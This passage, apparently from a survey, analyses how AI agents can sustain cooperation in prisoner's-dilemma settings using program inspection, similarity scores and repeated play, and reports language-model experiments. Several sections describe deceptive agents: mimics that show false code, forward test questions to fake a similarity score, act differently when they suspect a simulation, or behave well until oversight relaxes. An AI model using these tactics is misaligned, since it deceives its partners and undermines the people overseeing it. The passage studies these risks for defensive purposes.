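Another approach is to run the other program instead of proving things about it. Two programs that simply simulate each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by stopping at random. With a small probability ε, such a program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. If ε is 0.05 and two of these programs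 meet, the chain averages 19 simulations and always ends in cooperation, which every program up the chain then copies. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, well below the 1 it could earn by cooperating.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proved a correspondence between games played by such programs and repeated games. The chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the chance of another round. The method is harder to use with three players, because each simulated program may then have to simulate two others. With ε = 0.05, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the expected number grows exponentially.

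An agent can simulate another program without anyone understanding how that program works, which makes simulation suitable for neural networks. But it needs a copy of the other agent, and developers keep their models private. A mimic may also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a simulation. This can't happen in the theory, where a program's only input is the other program, but a real agent might notice that no money has moved.

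Agents may also have partial information about each other, such as which model family a partner belongs to or how it answers a few test questions. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a set of probabilities over the programs it might be facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both the level of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the level that replicator dynamics selected. However, the information in their model always derives from the program the other player submitted, so it may be vague but a mimic can't falsify it.

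### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people wrote the programs in this literature by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write them. The models first read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time with the original code and 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in it with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The strategies came from a public research library and were not designed to fool these models, so a mimic's code might be harder to judge.

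Agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent submitted a program that could read the other program's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent saw the code its opponent had just used. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. GPT-4o classified the programs, and only the agents told to deceive often wrote ones it judged to be designed mainly to mislead. These agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

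Under replicator dynamics, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the plain payoff maximisers took over in a game of collecting coins on a grid. This is only weak evidence about strangers, because the agents faced the same opponent throughout, and after the first stage their programs relied much less on the opponent's code and more on the history of play. The evidence is also limited because one model wrote all the programs and the set-up guaranteed that the code an agent read was the code that ran.

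### Proving which program is running

Without that guarantee, a mimic can show CliqueBot and run a different program. With the standard values, honest agents then do better by cooperating only if more than a third of the displayed programs are genuine, which is the same break-even point as with any stranger. Even above that point, mimics spread as they do with any other sign that takes no effort to copy.

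Verification would have to establish several things:

1. The program on display is the one that will act. This has to cover the model weights, the owner's instructions and any tools, since a change to any of them can change the agent's behaviour.
2. The program's answer settles the action. If the buyer's program returns "pay" but its owner can reverse the payment the next day, reading the program tells the seller little.
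3. The program stays in place until the deal is complete. Otherwise an owner can pass the inspection and swap the program before the work begins.

Cryptography can help with the first of these. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. Some processors can sign a hash of the software they have loaded, which lets an outsider check what is running without seeing the code. This suits CliqueBot, which only needs to know whether two programs are identical. But agents from rival developers will have different hashes, and no one can tell from a hash how an unfamiliar program behaves. DupocBot needs the code itself, which developers have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

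### Measuring similarity instead of reading code

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, proposed a model that needs much less disclosure. Each owner submits a policy, which receives a single number, a noisy measure of how differently the two policies act, and chooses its action based on that number. This also avoids having neural networks read each other, which is difficult in practice because at least one would have to take as input a network at least as large as itself.

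The simplest useful policy cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise. In one example, the number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the first player cooperates when its noise is below 0.25, a quarter of the time, and the second when its noise is below 0.5, half the time.

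If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. It now defects 20% of the time, but the gap of 0.1 also makes its partner defect 10% of the time. With the example's payoffs, which correspond to G = L = 0.5, the first player's average payoff falls from 1 to 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its threshold.

This holds only if the temptation is fairly small. With the standard values, where G is 1, the same change raises the player's payoff from 1 to 1.04, so the players cannot sustain full cooperation. The highest threshold they can both sustain is two thirds, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and earns about 0.78, still far more than under mutual defection.

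The main theorem covers any two-player game and any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Each such outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. A single number can therefore support every cooperative outcome that full access to the other's code can support. However, the proof uses a measure that is 0 if the partner submitted exactly the agreed policy and 1 otherwise, and somebody would have to build such a measure and make it credible. A second theorem shows that under more natural conditions, including that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does, the best equilibrium in games like the example gives both players the same payoff.

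A defector can keep a green beard, a marker that cooperators use to recognize each other, and still defect. Oesterheld and colleagues instead assume credible information about how similarly the two policies make the present decision. In their model, a policy that defects more often becomes measurably different from a cooperative partner's policy, and the partner responds.

The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies, using a harder version of the dilemma in which cooperating means approximating a complicated function. Mutual cooperation gave −1 and mutual defection −5. When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning the best response to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies has no advantage until its partner also uses such a policy, and neither network was likely to find one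 by chance.

Oesterheld and colleagues then trained each network in advance to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. After this, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the advance training but soon cooperated less when they trained against each other. Learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare a network for a partner trained to defect, as the researchers acknowledge, and a mimic is such a partner.

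### What language models do with a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with G = L = 1. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and ran ten trials at each percentage. The percentage described how alike the two agents were in how they reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the model that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent saw the same information.

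When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

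Many of the cooperating models treated the score as the probability s that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. The break-even value of s is again L/(1 + L), which is 50% in this game. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperation so that the break-even score fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating at much lower scores.

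Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what a similar partner will do. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and so recommends defecting even against an exact copy. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute because, in their model, owners choose whole policies, and the measured difference changes with the policy. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, however, the score is fixed before the model acts, so a model with a score of 90% keeps it even if it defects.

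The models were also poor at distinguishing meaningful scores from meaningless ones. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told the models the source of the score. The sources ranged from moral dilemmas and expert-level exam questions to a survey of everyday interests, and the choice of source made little difference. As a control, they told the models that some scores came from comparing sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the others.

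Kundu and colleagues then computed real scores for pairs of models, using 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. One kind of score usually measured how often the two models gave the same answer. For the other kind, a model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the partner was to itself. The table shows the models' average payoff with each kind of score, rescaled so that mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1.

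| Source of the questions | Measured agreement | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-theory problems | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Personality test | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Moral choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Expert-level exam | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The overestimate is clearest on the exam, where the models judged one another to be very similar even though their answers differed so much that the measured similarity scores led to almost universal defection. Their judgements also depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged, so they are a poor way to identify a defector, even though they raised average payoffs among these five models.

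A defector may not need to cheat on the test. Scores other than measured agreement on the exam ranged from 62 to 99%, high enough for several models to cooperate, and GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score. A deliberate mimic could score close to 100% by forwarding every test question to its partner's model and returning that model's answers, and then defect. For a score to be trustworthy, it would have to come from the agent that will make the deal, the questions would have to predict this particular decision, and the agent would have to be unable to tell the test from a real deal. Kundu and colleagues warn against using unverifiable scores in deployed systems.

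### Recognising copies by their opening moves

Agents that meet for more than one round can test similarity through play. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, studied 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in populations of 2 to 14 players. At each step, one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, produced a copy that replaced a randomly chosen player. This continued until only one strategy was left. They also used an evolutionary algorithm to train three new strategies to take over such populations.

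Two of these evolved a version of Robson's secret handshake without being programmed to. TF1 opens with two cooperations and a defection, and continues to cooperate only if its partner did the same. When TF2 meets its own kind, it opens with a cooperation and two defections, then cooperates. The strategies that best resisted invasion had handshakes like these.

Any opponent can copy an opening, so protection against mimics depends on how a strategy plays after it. Handshake, an older strategy in the study, keeps cooperating after the right opening even if its partner then defects, so a mimic that knows the opening can exploit it in every later round. TF1 answers later defections with defection, so a mimic can exploit it only briefly.

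Copies of the same strategy lose little by using a handshake. In a 20-round match with the standard payoffs, two TF1 players lose one round of cooperation and earn 19 points each instead of 20. Handshakes sacrifice far more cooperation with other strategies. Only one other strategy in the study established cooperation with TF1, and it took about 20 rounds. TF2 defects against nearly every strategy outside a small group with similar openings. TF1 and TF2 don't even cooperate with each other, though the same researchers trained them with the same method. Two developers who each evolved a private handshake could expect their agents to fail to cooperate for the same reason.

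The third trained strategy, TF3, has no handshake. It was trained with a 1% chance of error in each move. It cooperates with any partner that cooperates, and tolerates a few defections before defecting for the rest of the match. The strategies best at invading other populations also generally never defected first but retaliated when a partner did. They can cooperate with a stranger without recognising it, provided the match lasts long enough for retaliation to matter.

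## Repeated meetings with the same partner

Retaliation deters a partner only if enough business is still to come. Suppose the publisher sends a new manual to the same agency every month. The buyer's agent follows a rule that game theorists call grim trigger. It pays honestly until the first time the seller delivers junk, then defects in every later round. The seller knows the rule and cares only about its own earnings.

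### How much future it takes

Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. A seller that works carefully every time earns 1 now, δ on average from the next round, δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A seller that delivers junk today earns 1 + G and then nothing, because the buyer never cooperates with it again. Careful work pays at least as well when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + G, which rearranges to

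δ ≥ G/(1 + G).

An honest seller earns 1 in each round, and the average number of rounds remaining is δ/(1 − δ), so the condition is that δ/(1 − δ) must be at least G. When G = 1, δ must be at least one half. If each round has a 10% chance of ending the match, nine more rounds remain on average, and a seller that cheats gives up 9 to gain 1.

Milder punishment deters less. Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A seller facing it can defect once for an extra G, accept a loss of L the next month while the buyer retaliates, and then return to cooperation. In that second month the seller earns 1 + L less than it would have by cooperating throughout, so tit-for-tat also needs δ ≥ G/(1 + L), which is two thirds with the standard values. If each round has a 40% chance of ending the match, grim trigger deters this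 seller and tit-for-tat doesn't. But under grim trigger, a single honest mistake ends cooperation for good.

These conditions only say that cooperation can last. Two agents that both expect defection will both defect, however long the match.

### Doubt about the partner

The buyer doesn't know what kind of seller it has. Say the seller is a conditional cooperator using grim trigger with probability p, and otherwise an overt defector. If the buyer opens with cooperation, it earns 1/(1 − δ) from the cooperator and loses L to the defector, after which it defects too. If it opens with defection, it earns 1 + G from the cooperator, once, and 0 from the defector. Opening with cooperation is at least as good when

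p ≥ L / (δ/(1 − δ) − G + L),

provided the denominator is positive. The formula gives a value above 1 whenever δ is below G/(1 + G), so in that case no p is high enough.

| Chance that a round ends the match | Average number of further rounds | Lowest p at which opening with cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.33 | none |

In long matches, a buyer should try cooperating even with a seller that is very probably a cheat, because it risks half a point once for a chance at ten. In a single meeting, by contrast, cooperating with every stranger loses points unless at least a third of them are honest.

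### A mimic that waits

An overt defector is a poor test of repeated play because it gives itself away in the first round. A more dangerous seller delivers k good translations and then junk. Its victim expects to earn

(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) − δᵏL.

With δ = 0.9 and k = 5, the victim's expected payoff is about 4.1 − 0.3 = 3.8, compared with 10 from an honest partner and 0 from refusing to play. In a match that lasts long enough for the betrayal to happen, the victim comes out ahead whenever k is greater than L. With L = 0.5, the gain from one good translation exceeds the loss from one bad one. The victim does better the longer the imitation lasts, and many matches end before the mimic defects. If k is 20 and each round has a 10% chance of ending the match, only 12% of matches reach the defection.

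The mimic also does badly, earning 4.1 + 0.59 × 2, or about 5.3, when it could have earned 10 by staying honest. If every round is the same, a selfish seller should either defect at once or never. Defecting now is worth 1 + G, and defecting one round later is worth 1 + δ(1 + G). Whichever is larger in the first round is larger in every round.

A delayed betrayal becomes profitable only if something changes during the match. The seller's owner may privately decide to retire the agent at the end of the week, in which case δ falls to zero for the seller while the buyer still thinks it is 0.9. Or the buyer may stop checking the work.

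A much larger order may also arrive. If the sixth order is for a whole product library instead of a manual, with every payoff multiplied by 20, a victim that has gained 5 so far now loses 10. Cheating on any order more than ten times the usual size would leave the victim worse off than if it had never dealt with the seller, and a large enough order can also tempt a seller that would have stayed honest at ordinary stakes. The result that the victim gains more from an imitator's earlier cooperation than it loses when cheated therefore depends on rounds being of similar size.

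### Imitating a cooperator until near the end

A known final round is the classic case of a change in the match. If both sides know that the contract runs for exactly 100 manuals, the seller has nothing to lose by cheating on the last one. Both therefore expect defection in round 100, so good behaviour in round 99 earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This implies that two selfish players who know each other to be selfish should never cooperate, but people in experiments often do.

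Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this with a small doubt. Let the buyer believe there is a probability q that the seller can only play tit-for-tat. In fact the seller is selfish and free to do as it likes. The argument goes as follows:

1. If the seller defects after the buyer has cooperated, it proves that it isn't the tit-for-tat type. Both then know the seller to be selfish, the unravelling argument applies, and the seller earns nothing more. Defecting is worth at most 1 + G in total.
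2. If the seller goes on copying tit-for-tat, the buyer learns nothing and still believes q. With n rounds left, the buyer can cooperate until the first betrayal and then defect for ever, which earns it at least qn − L on average.
3. An agent that plays tit-for-tat never finishes far behind its partner, because each exploitation it suffers gets an answer. The gap is at most 1 + G + L. The seller can therefore count on nearly as much as the buyer, an amount that grows with n.
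4. With enough rounds left, this amount is larger than 1 + G, and the seller copies tit-for-tat with certainty.

Enough means more than (2(1 + G) + 4L + 2q)/q rounds, which is 62 with the standard values and q = 0.1. The selfish seller therefore behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 38 rounds of a 100-round match, and at least the first 938 of a 1,000-round match. The threshold is the same for any match length but rises as q falls, reaching 602 if the buyer assigns only a 1% probability to tit-for-tat.

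These figures are upper limits on how long the risky final stretch can be, and Kreps and colleagues point out that the limits are loose. In one of their examples, the buyer is certain that it faces tit-for-tat, so defection should occur only in the last round, but the formula allows for it in the last ten.

A few genuine conditional cooperators can lead many selfish agents to cooperate, because the selfish agents want to be mistaken for them. The model needs the imitated type to be one that retaliates. If the buyer thought the seller might be an agent that cooperates no matter what, the buyer would exploit the seller, and the seller would gain nothing from the resemblance.

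Cooperation can last even when the buyer isn't fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a version in which the buyer knows that the seller is selfish, but the seller isn't sure that the buyer knows. The seller keeps acting trustworthy in the hope of being believed, and the buyer pretends to believe it because both profit from the pretence. The same holds with further layers of uncertainty (the seller knows that the buyer knows, but the buyer isn't sure of that). Cooperation survives until near the end as long as the seller's selfishness isn't common knowledge.

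In another, less robust version, each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. Cooperation is then possible, but only if the suspicion is mutual and each player expects the other to cooperate. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium.

Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat explanation on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their behaviour well. In de Melo and colleagues' games, GPT-5.2 defected against generous partners in the last round, which also fits the explanation.

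If owners copy whichever agents earn most, a known last round does more damage to cooperation. A strategy that defects in the last round does better than one that never defects, a strategy that defects in the last two rounds then beats that one, and so on back toward the first round. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated such selection and found that exploitation eventually wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. Keeping the number of rounds vague helps, since *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very slight lack of common knowledge about that number makes cooperation possible again.

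### Starting small, and the fear of meeting someone worse

So far, a seller that cheats has been unable to switch buyers. In an open market, it can leave the buyer it cheated and find one that has never heard of it. If every new buyer starts by cooperating, the seller can cheat a new one each month and earn 2 every time, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

In Ray's summary of *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1995), the model's agents meet at random, know nothing about each other's past and decide for themselves whether to stay together. Some are myopic, meaning that they give no weight to the future. In equilibrium, a new pair goes through a testing phase and cooperates fully only if both pass. Surprisingly, the myopic agents make cooperation possible, because they make it unpleasant to look for a new partner, so agents that have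 found a good one are careful to keep it.

Both effects appear in a made-up example much simpler than the model. Half of the agents looking for partners are myopic and always defect. The rest give the next round a weight of 0.9, and a pair stays together until somebody defects. Each new pair plays one test round at a tenth of the normal stakes. An established partnership is then worth 10 to each side, while starting again with a stranger is worth about 8.2, because it takes two tries on average to find a patient partner. An agent that cheats its established partner gains 1 in the current round but loses the difference of 1.8 from the next round on, which is worth about 1.6 after weighting by 0.9, so it stays honest.

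If every agent is patient, partnerships break down. The next stranger is sure to be a good one, so a fresh start is worth 9.1 and an agent loses only 0.8 by cheating. If only half the agents are patient, making that half more patient strengthens cooperation. Raising their weight from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the loss from cheating to nearly 1.8. Ghosh and Ray also found that increasing the share of patient agents affects cooperation very differently from making patient agents more patient.

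The first round, which tests the partner, has to be played at low stakes. If it is played at full stakes and half the agents are myopic, a patient agent does better by about 0.14 if it defects in that round, because cooperating carries an even chance of meeting a defector and losing 0.5.

Two patient agents might prefer to skip the test and start at full stakes. But if all new pairs did this, an agent that defected could start again with a new partner and lose nothing. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, argue that doubt about the partner's patience prevents this, because neither agent can safely skip the test while the other might be myopic.

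Starting with small stakes screens out impatient agents, but a mimic can pass easily. Myopic agents fail because they defect even when the temptation is a tenth of its usual size. A defector that can wait one round gives up a payoff of about 0.1, passes, and then cheats at full stakes. A patient agent has no reason to fail this test, even if its owner plans to shut it down after one big job.

A match of two rounds shows how fast the stakes can grow before a deceived partner loses overall. A share x of the total stakes is in the first round, and the partner is a conditional cooperator that will cooperate in the second round if the first goes well. A selfish agent earns 2x if it defects at once and x + 2(1 − x) if it cooperates first and then defects, so it prefers to wait if x is below two thirds. The partner it deceives ends up with x − 0.5(1 − x), which is positive only if x is above one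 third. If x is between one third and two thirds, the selfish agent imitates a cooperator in the first round and the deceived partner still comes out ahead. If x is below one third, the imitation works just as well, but the partner ends up with a loss.

In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) ran a similar experiment, in which people played a prisoner's dilemma twice and could choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. They assumed that some people, though not all, want to cooperate if the other person is likely enough to cooperate too. Under that assumption, the stakes should be higher in the second round than in the first, but not too much higher.

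In a longer relationship, a buyer can protect itself by never risking more than it has gained so far. With L = 0.5, an order can be up to twice as large as all past gains. After a first order of size 1, the next ones can be 2, 6 and 18, tripling each time, and a betrayal on any of these later orders leaves the buyer with no net loss. The mimic can still make a large gain, since cheating on the size-18 order earns it 36.

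### Checking the partner less often

All of this assumes that the buyer sees whether the seller cooperated. But a plausible translation can be worthless, and somebody has to read it to find out. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a model around the effort of checking. It defines trusting a partner as checking it less often. This definition separates trust from cooperation and lets an outsider measure trust by counting checks, without looking inside the agent.

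In the model, an agent pays ε to learn whether its partner cooperated in a given round. Five strategies compete:

- Two are unconditional. One always cooperates and the other always defects, so neither pays for checks.
- Tit-for-tat checks every round.
- The trusting cooperator starts as tit-for-tat. Once it has seen enough cooperation (the threshold was three in most runs), it cooperates without looking and checks only with probability c per round. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the match.
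- The trust exploiter cooperates until the trusting cooperator relaxes, and then defects in every round.

The exploiter is a delayed mimic that knows its victim's threshold. Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well until its developer relaxes oversight.

Their formulas show the size of the loss in a 50-round match with the standard payoffs, ε = 0.25 and c = 0.25. After the threshold, the exploiter gets away with an average of four defections and finishes with about 10 points, while its victim finishes with −10.5. The victim loses only 2 points from being exploited. It loses nearly 11 more because it keeps spending points on a check in each of the remaining 43 or so rounds, even though it already knows its partner is a defector. It would have avoided most of the loss by leaving once it knew.

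The exploiter still does worse than honest agents. Two trusting cooperators earn about 46 points each, and two tit-for-tat players, who check all the time, earn 37.5. An exploiter in a population of trusting cooperators earns only 10, so it doesn't spread. It does better as checks become rarer. If c is 4%, it earns 45 points against the honest agents' 49, and below about 3.5%, exploiting trust earns more than returning it. In these calculations, a surprisingly low rate of checking is enough to make exploitation the worse strategy.

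Perret and colleagues modeled a population of 100 agents that tend to copy those with higher payoffs, with new strategies occasionally appearing at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, larger payoff deductions for checking drove out tit-for-tat. The trusting cooperator was the most common strategy at intermediate deductions, and unconditional defectors were the most common at large ones. Adding both the trusting cooperator and its exploiter to the other three strategies raised cooperation at every deduction they tried. In coordination games, where an agent has no temptation to defect if its partner cooperates, trusting strategies made little difference, because agents that always cooperate do well there and never lose payoff to checking.

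When two tit-for-tat players meet, the first accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation. A trusting cooperator checks its partner's moves in only some rounds, so it can miss the accident and keep cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting strategies raised cooperation most when agents made the wrong move 2–3% of the time, and they still helped at 10%. With errors, they helped in coordination games too. More errors favoured unconditional defectors, but trusting cooperators remained common even at a 5% error rate. Reducing how often they checked from 25% to 4% of rounds increased cooperation in the milder games but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma.

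Perret and colleagues provide the best evidence in the repeated-play literature that trust can survive an agent designed to abuse it, but the exploiter they model is fairly crude. Once it defects, it never cooperates again, so the first check after that exposes it for good. It can't defect occasionally and pass that off as an error. The trusting agents are just as rigid, since their threshold and rate of checking can't evolve and they never regain trust once they lose it. Perret and colleagues call studying more complex deceivers an important next step.

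### Language models in repeated matches

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of this kind, pitting language models from OpenAI and Google, and in one tournament Anthropic, against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The researchers told each model to maximise its total score and, before each move, showed it the history of the match and the chance that the current round would be the last.

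Most of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies of each of twelve strategies. Everybody played everybody, the more successful strategies then gained copies at the expense of the others, and this went on for five phases. These are the models' cooperation rates:

| Models | Chance that a round ends the match | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% | |
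| the same | 25% | 47% | 80% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% | |
| the same | 25% | 77% | 87% | |
| the same | 75% | 2% | 96% | |
| the same, with a random player added in each phase | 10% | 84% | 87% | |
| the same and Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

In the 75% tournament, matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, too short for any belief about the partner to justify cooperation. Gemini almost always defected and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and was extinct by the third phase. Its average score was still close to Gemini's, 2.17 against 2.21, probably because it missed the later phases, when Gemini had to play against other defectors.

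The models explained every move in a short paragraph. In a sample of these explanations from all seven tournaments, Google's models mentioned the length of the match 94% of the time and OpenAI's models 76%. In one of the few cases where Gemini cooperated in the 75% tournament, it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds, at which cooperating would have been reasonable. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as a sign that the written reasoning drives the choice.

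At the other ending probabilities, the developers' models differed more in how they responded to defection than in how often they cooperated. All three nearly always continued a run of mutual cooperation. The figures below come from the tournament in which the models played each other, a Bayesian program and a random player. The last column is an extrapolation that assumes a model would keep the same rates against a partner that never cooperates again.

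| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | Implied cooperation with a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 14% |

If the extrapolation were right, a mimic that turned on Claude 3 Haiku would earn 2 points in about half of the later rounds, slightly more on average than the 1 point per round it gets by staying honest. No number of future rounds would then deter it. A model shown a long run of defections would presumably stop forgiving at some point, so the true figure is probably lower. These are also small, old models. But the calculation shows how a tendency to forgive can look good in a friendly tournament, where Claude did better than GPT-4o mini, and still remove the deterrent that cooperation depends on.

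The study can't settle the matter because it included no delayed mimic, a strategy that builds up trust and then betrays it. One of the classic strategies, Prober, defects in the second round to see what happens, and another opens with a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and with 24 agents, it means little if a strategy gains or loses a copy or two.

### Models that write a strategy in advance

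Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write a complete strategy before play started, which a person can inspect before using it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, and GPT-4o turned them all into code. They did this with three kinds of prompt: a direct one, one that made the model criticise and revise its first attempt, and one that disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. (Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for scientists who could hide their findings from a colleague. It did not mind when the scientists became commercial engineers.)

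The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. Cooperative and neutral ones mostly behaved like tit-for-tat. Aggressive ones typically opened with defection, so they were overt defectors more than mimics. Willis and colleagues then used the same kind of selection as Knight and colleagues. In populations of 12 agents, they replaced random agents with copies of high scorers until all 12 had the same attitude. In some runs, they also flipped 10% of all moves at random.

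Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure in May with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of populations that ended up all aggressive with the direct prompt. If attitude did not affect success, the figure would be 33% for populations that started with equal numbers of each attitude and 67% for those that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12.

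| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |

Aggression did worse than chance in every cell, though only slightly in some, and errors helped it in nearly all of them. Willis and colleagues suggest that a restrained aggressor can pass off its defections as accidents when moves sometimes go wrong, whereas without errors any break in a run of cooperation is clearly an attempt to exploit the partner. The forgiveness that keeps honest partners from punishing one another's mistakes also protects this aggressor.

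After each of the four newer models revised its own strategies, its aggressive strategies earned more relative to its cooperative ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of populations that became entirely aggressive from an equal start rose from 2% to 23%. With GPT-5.4 Mini, that share rose only from 2% to 4%, and 70% of populations became entirely cooperative, the highest share in the study. The worst result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised prompt, an initial aggressive majority and errors, when 77% of populations became entirely aggressive.

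Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's developer predicts the outcome better than its generation does, but the evidence is weak. With the direct prompt and an equal start, only Gemini 3.1 Pro differed significantly from the others, and one of the models it differed from was Gemini 2.5 Flash, also made by Google. Each model also coded its own strategies this time, so a developer's results may partly reflect how well its model programs, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges. A later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents and a different form of selection, found that newer models made outcomes worse.

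In both studies, each population contained strategies from only one model, so agents from rival developers never met. Neither study describes a strategy that earns trust in order to betray it. Average cooperation rates would hardly reveal one, because an agent that cooperates for 990 rounds and defects in the last ten still cooperates 99% of the time. Of all these contests, only the simulations by Perret and colleagues deliberately included a true delayed mimic, and those simulations involved no language models.

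## Changing partners and what each can observe

A seller that expects to meet the same buyer again has a reason to behave. Suppose the publisher's agent uses a different agency every month, and each agency's agent has a new customer every month. Game theorists model such a market as N agents that form new random pairs each round and play one prisoner's dilemma. The victim of a defection may not meet the cheat again for years, so any punishment has to come from other agents. Whether they can punish the cheat depends on what they can observe.

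The examples use 10,000 agents and a continuation probability δ of 0.99, which means 99 further rounds on average. If an agent and all its partners always cooperate, the agent earns a weighted total of 1/(1 − δ), or 100.

### Contagion among anonymous agents

With the least information, an agent sees only what its own partners do to it and can't recognise any of them later. The economists Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that cooperation is possible even then. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everybody. Economists call this contagion. The first defection turns the victim into a second defector. Both defect against new partners in the next round, which makes four defectors, and the number keeps doubling until defectors start to meet one another. In a group of 10,000, more than half are defecting after 13 rounds and nearly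 all after 17.

A cheat therefore destroys the market it exploits. If it keeps defecting, it earns 2 from nearly every partner for about ten rounds and then less and less, for a weighted total of about 24 instead of 100. Larger groups hardly weaken the threat, because the time to collapse grows only with the logarithm of N. A group of a million agents would take about seven more rounds to collapse than a group of 10,000.

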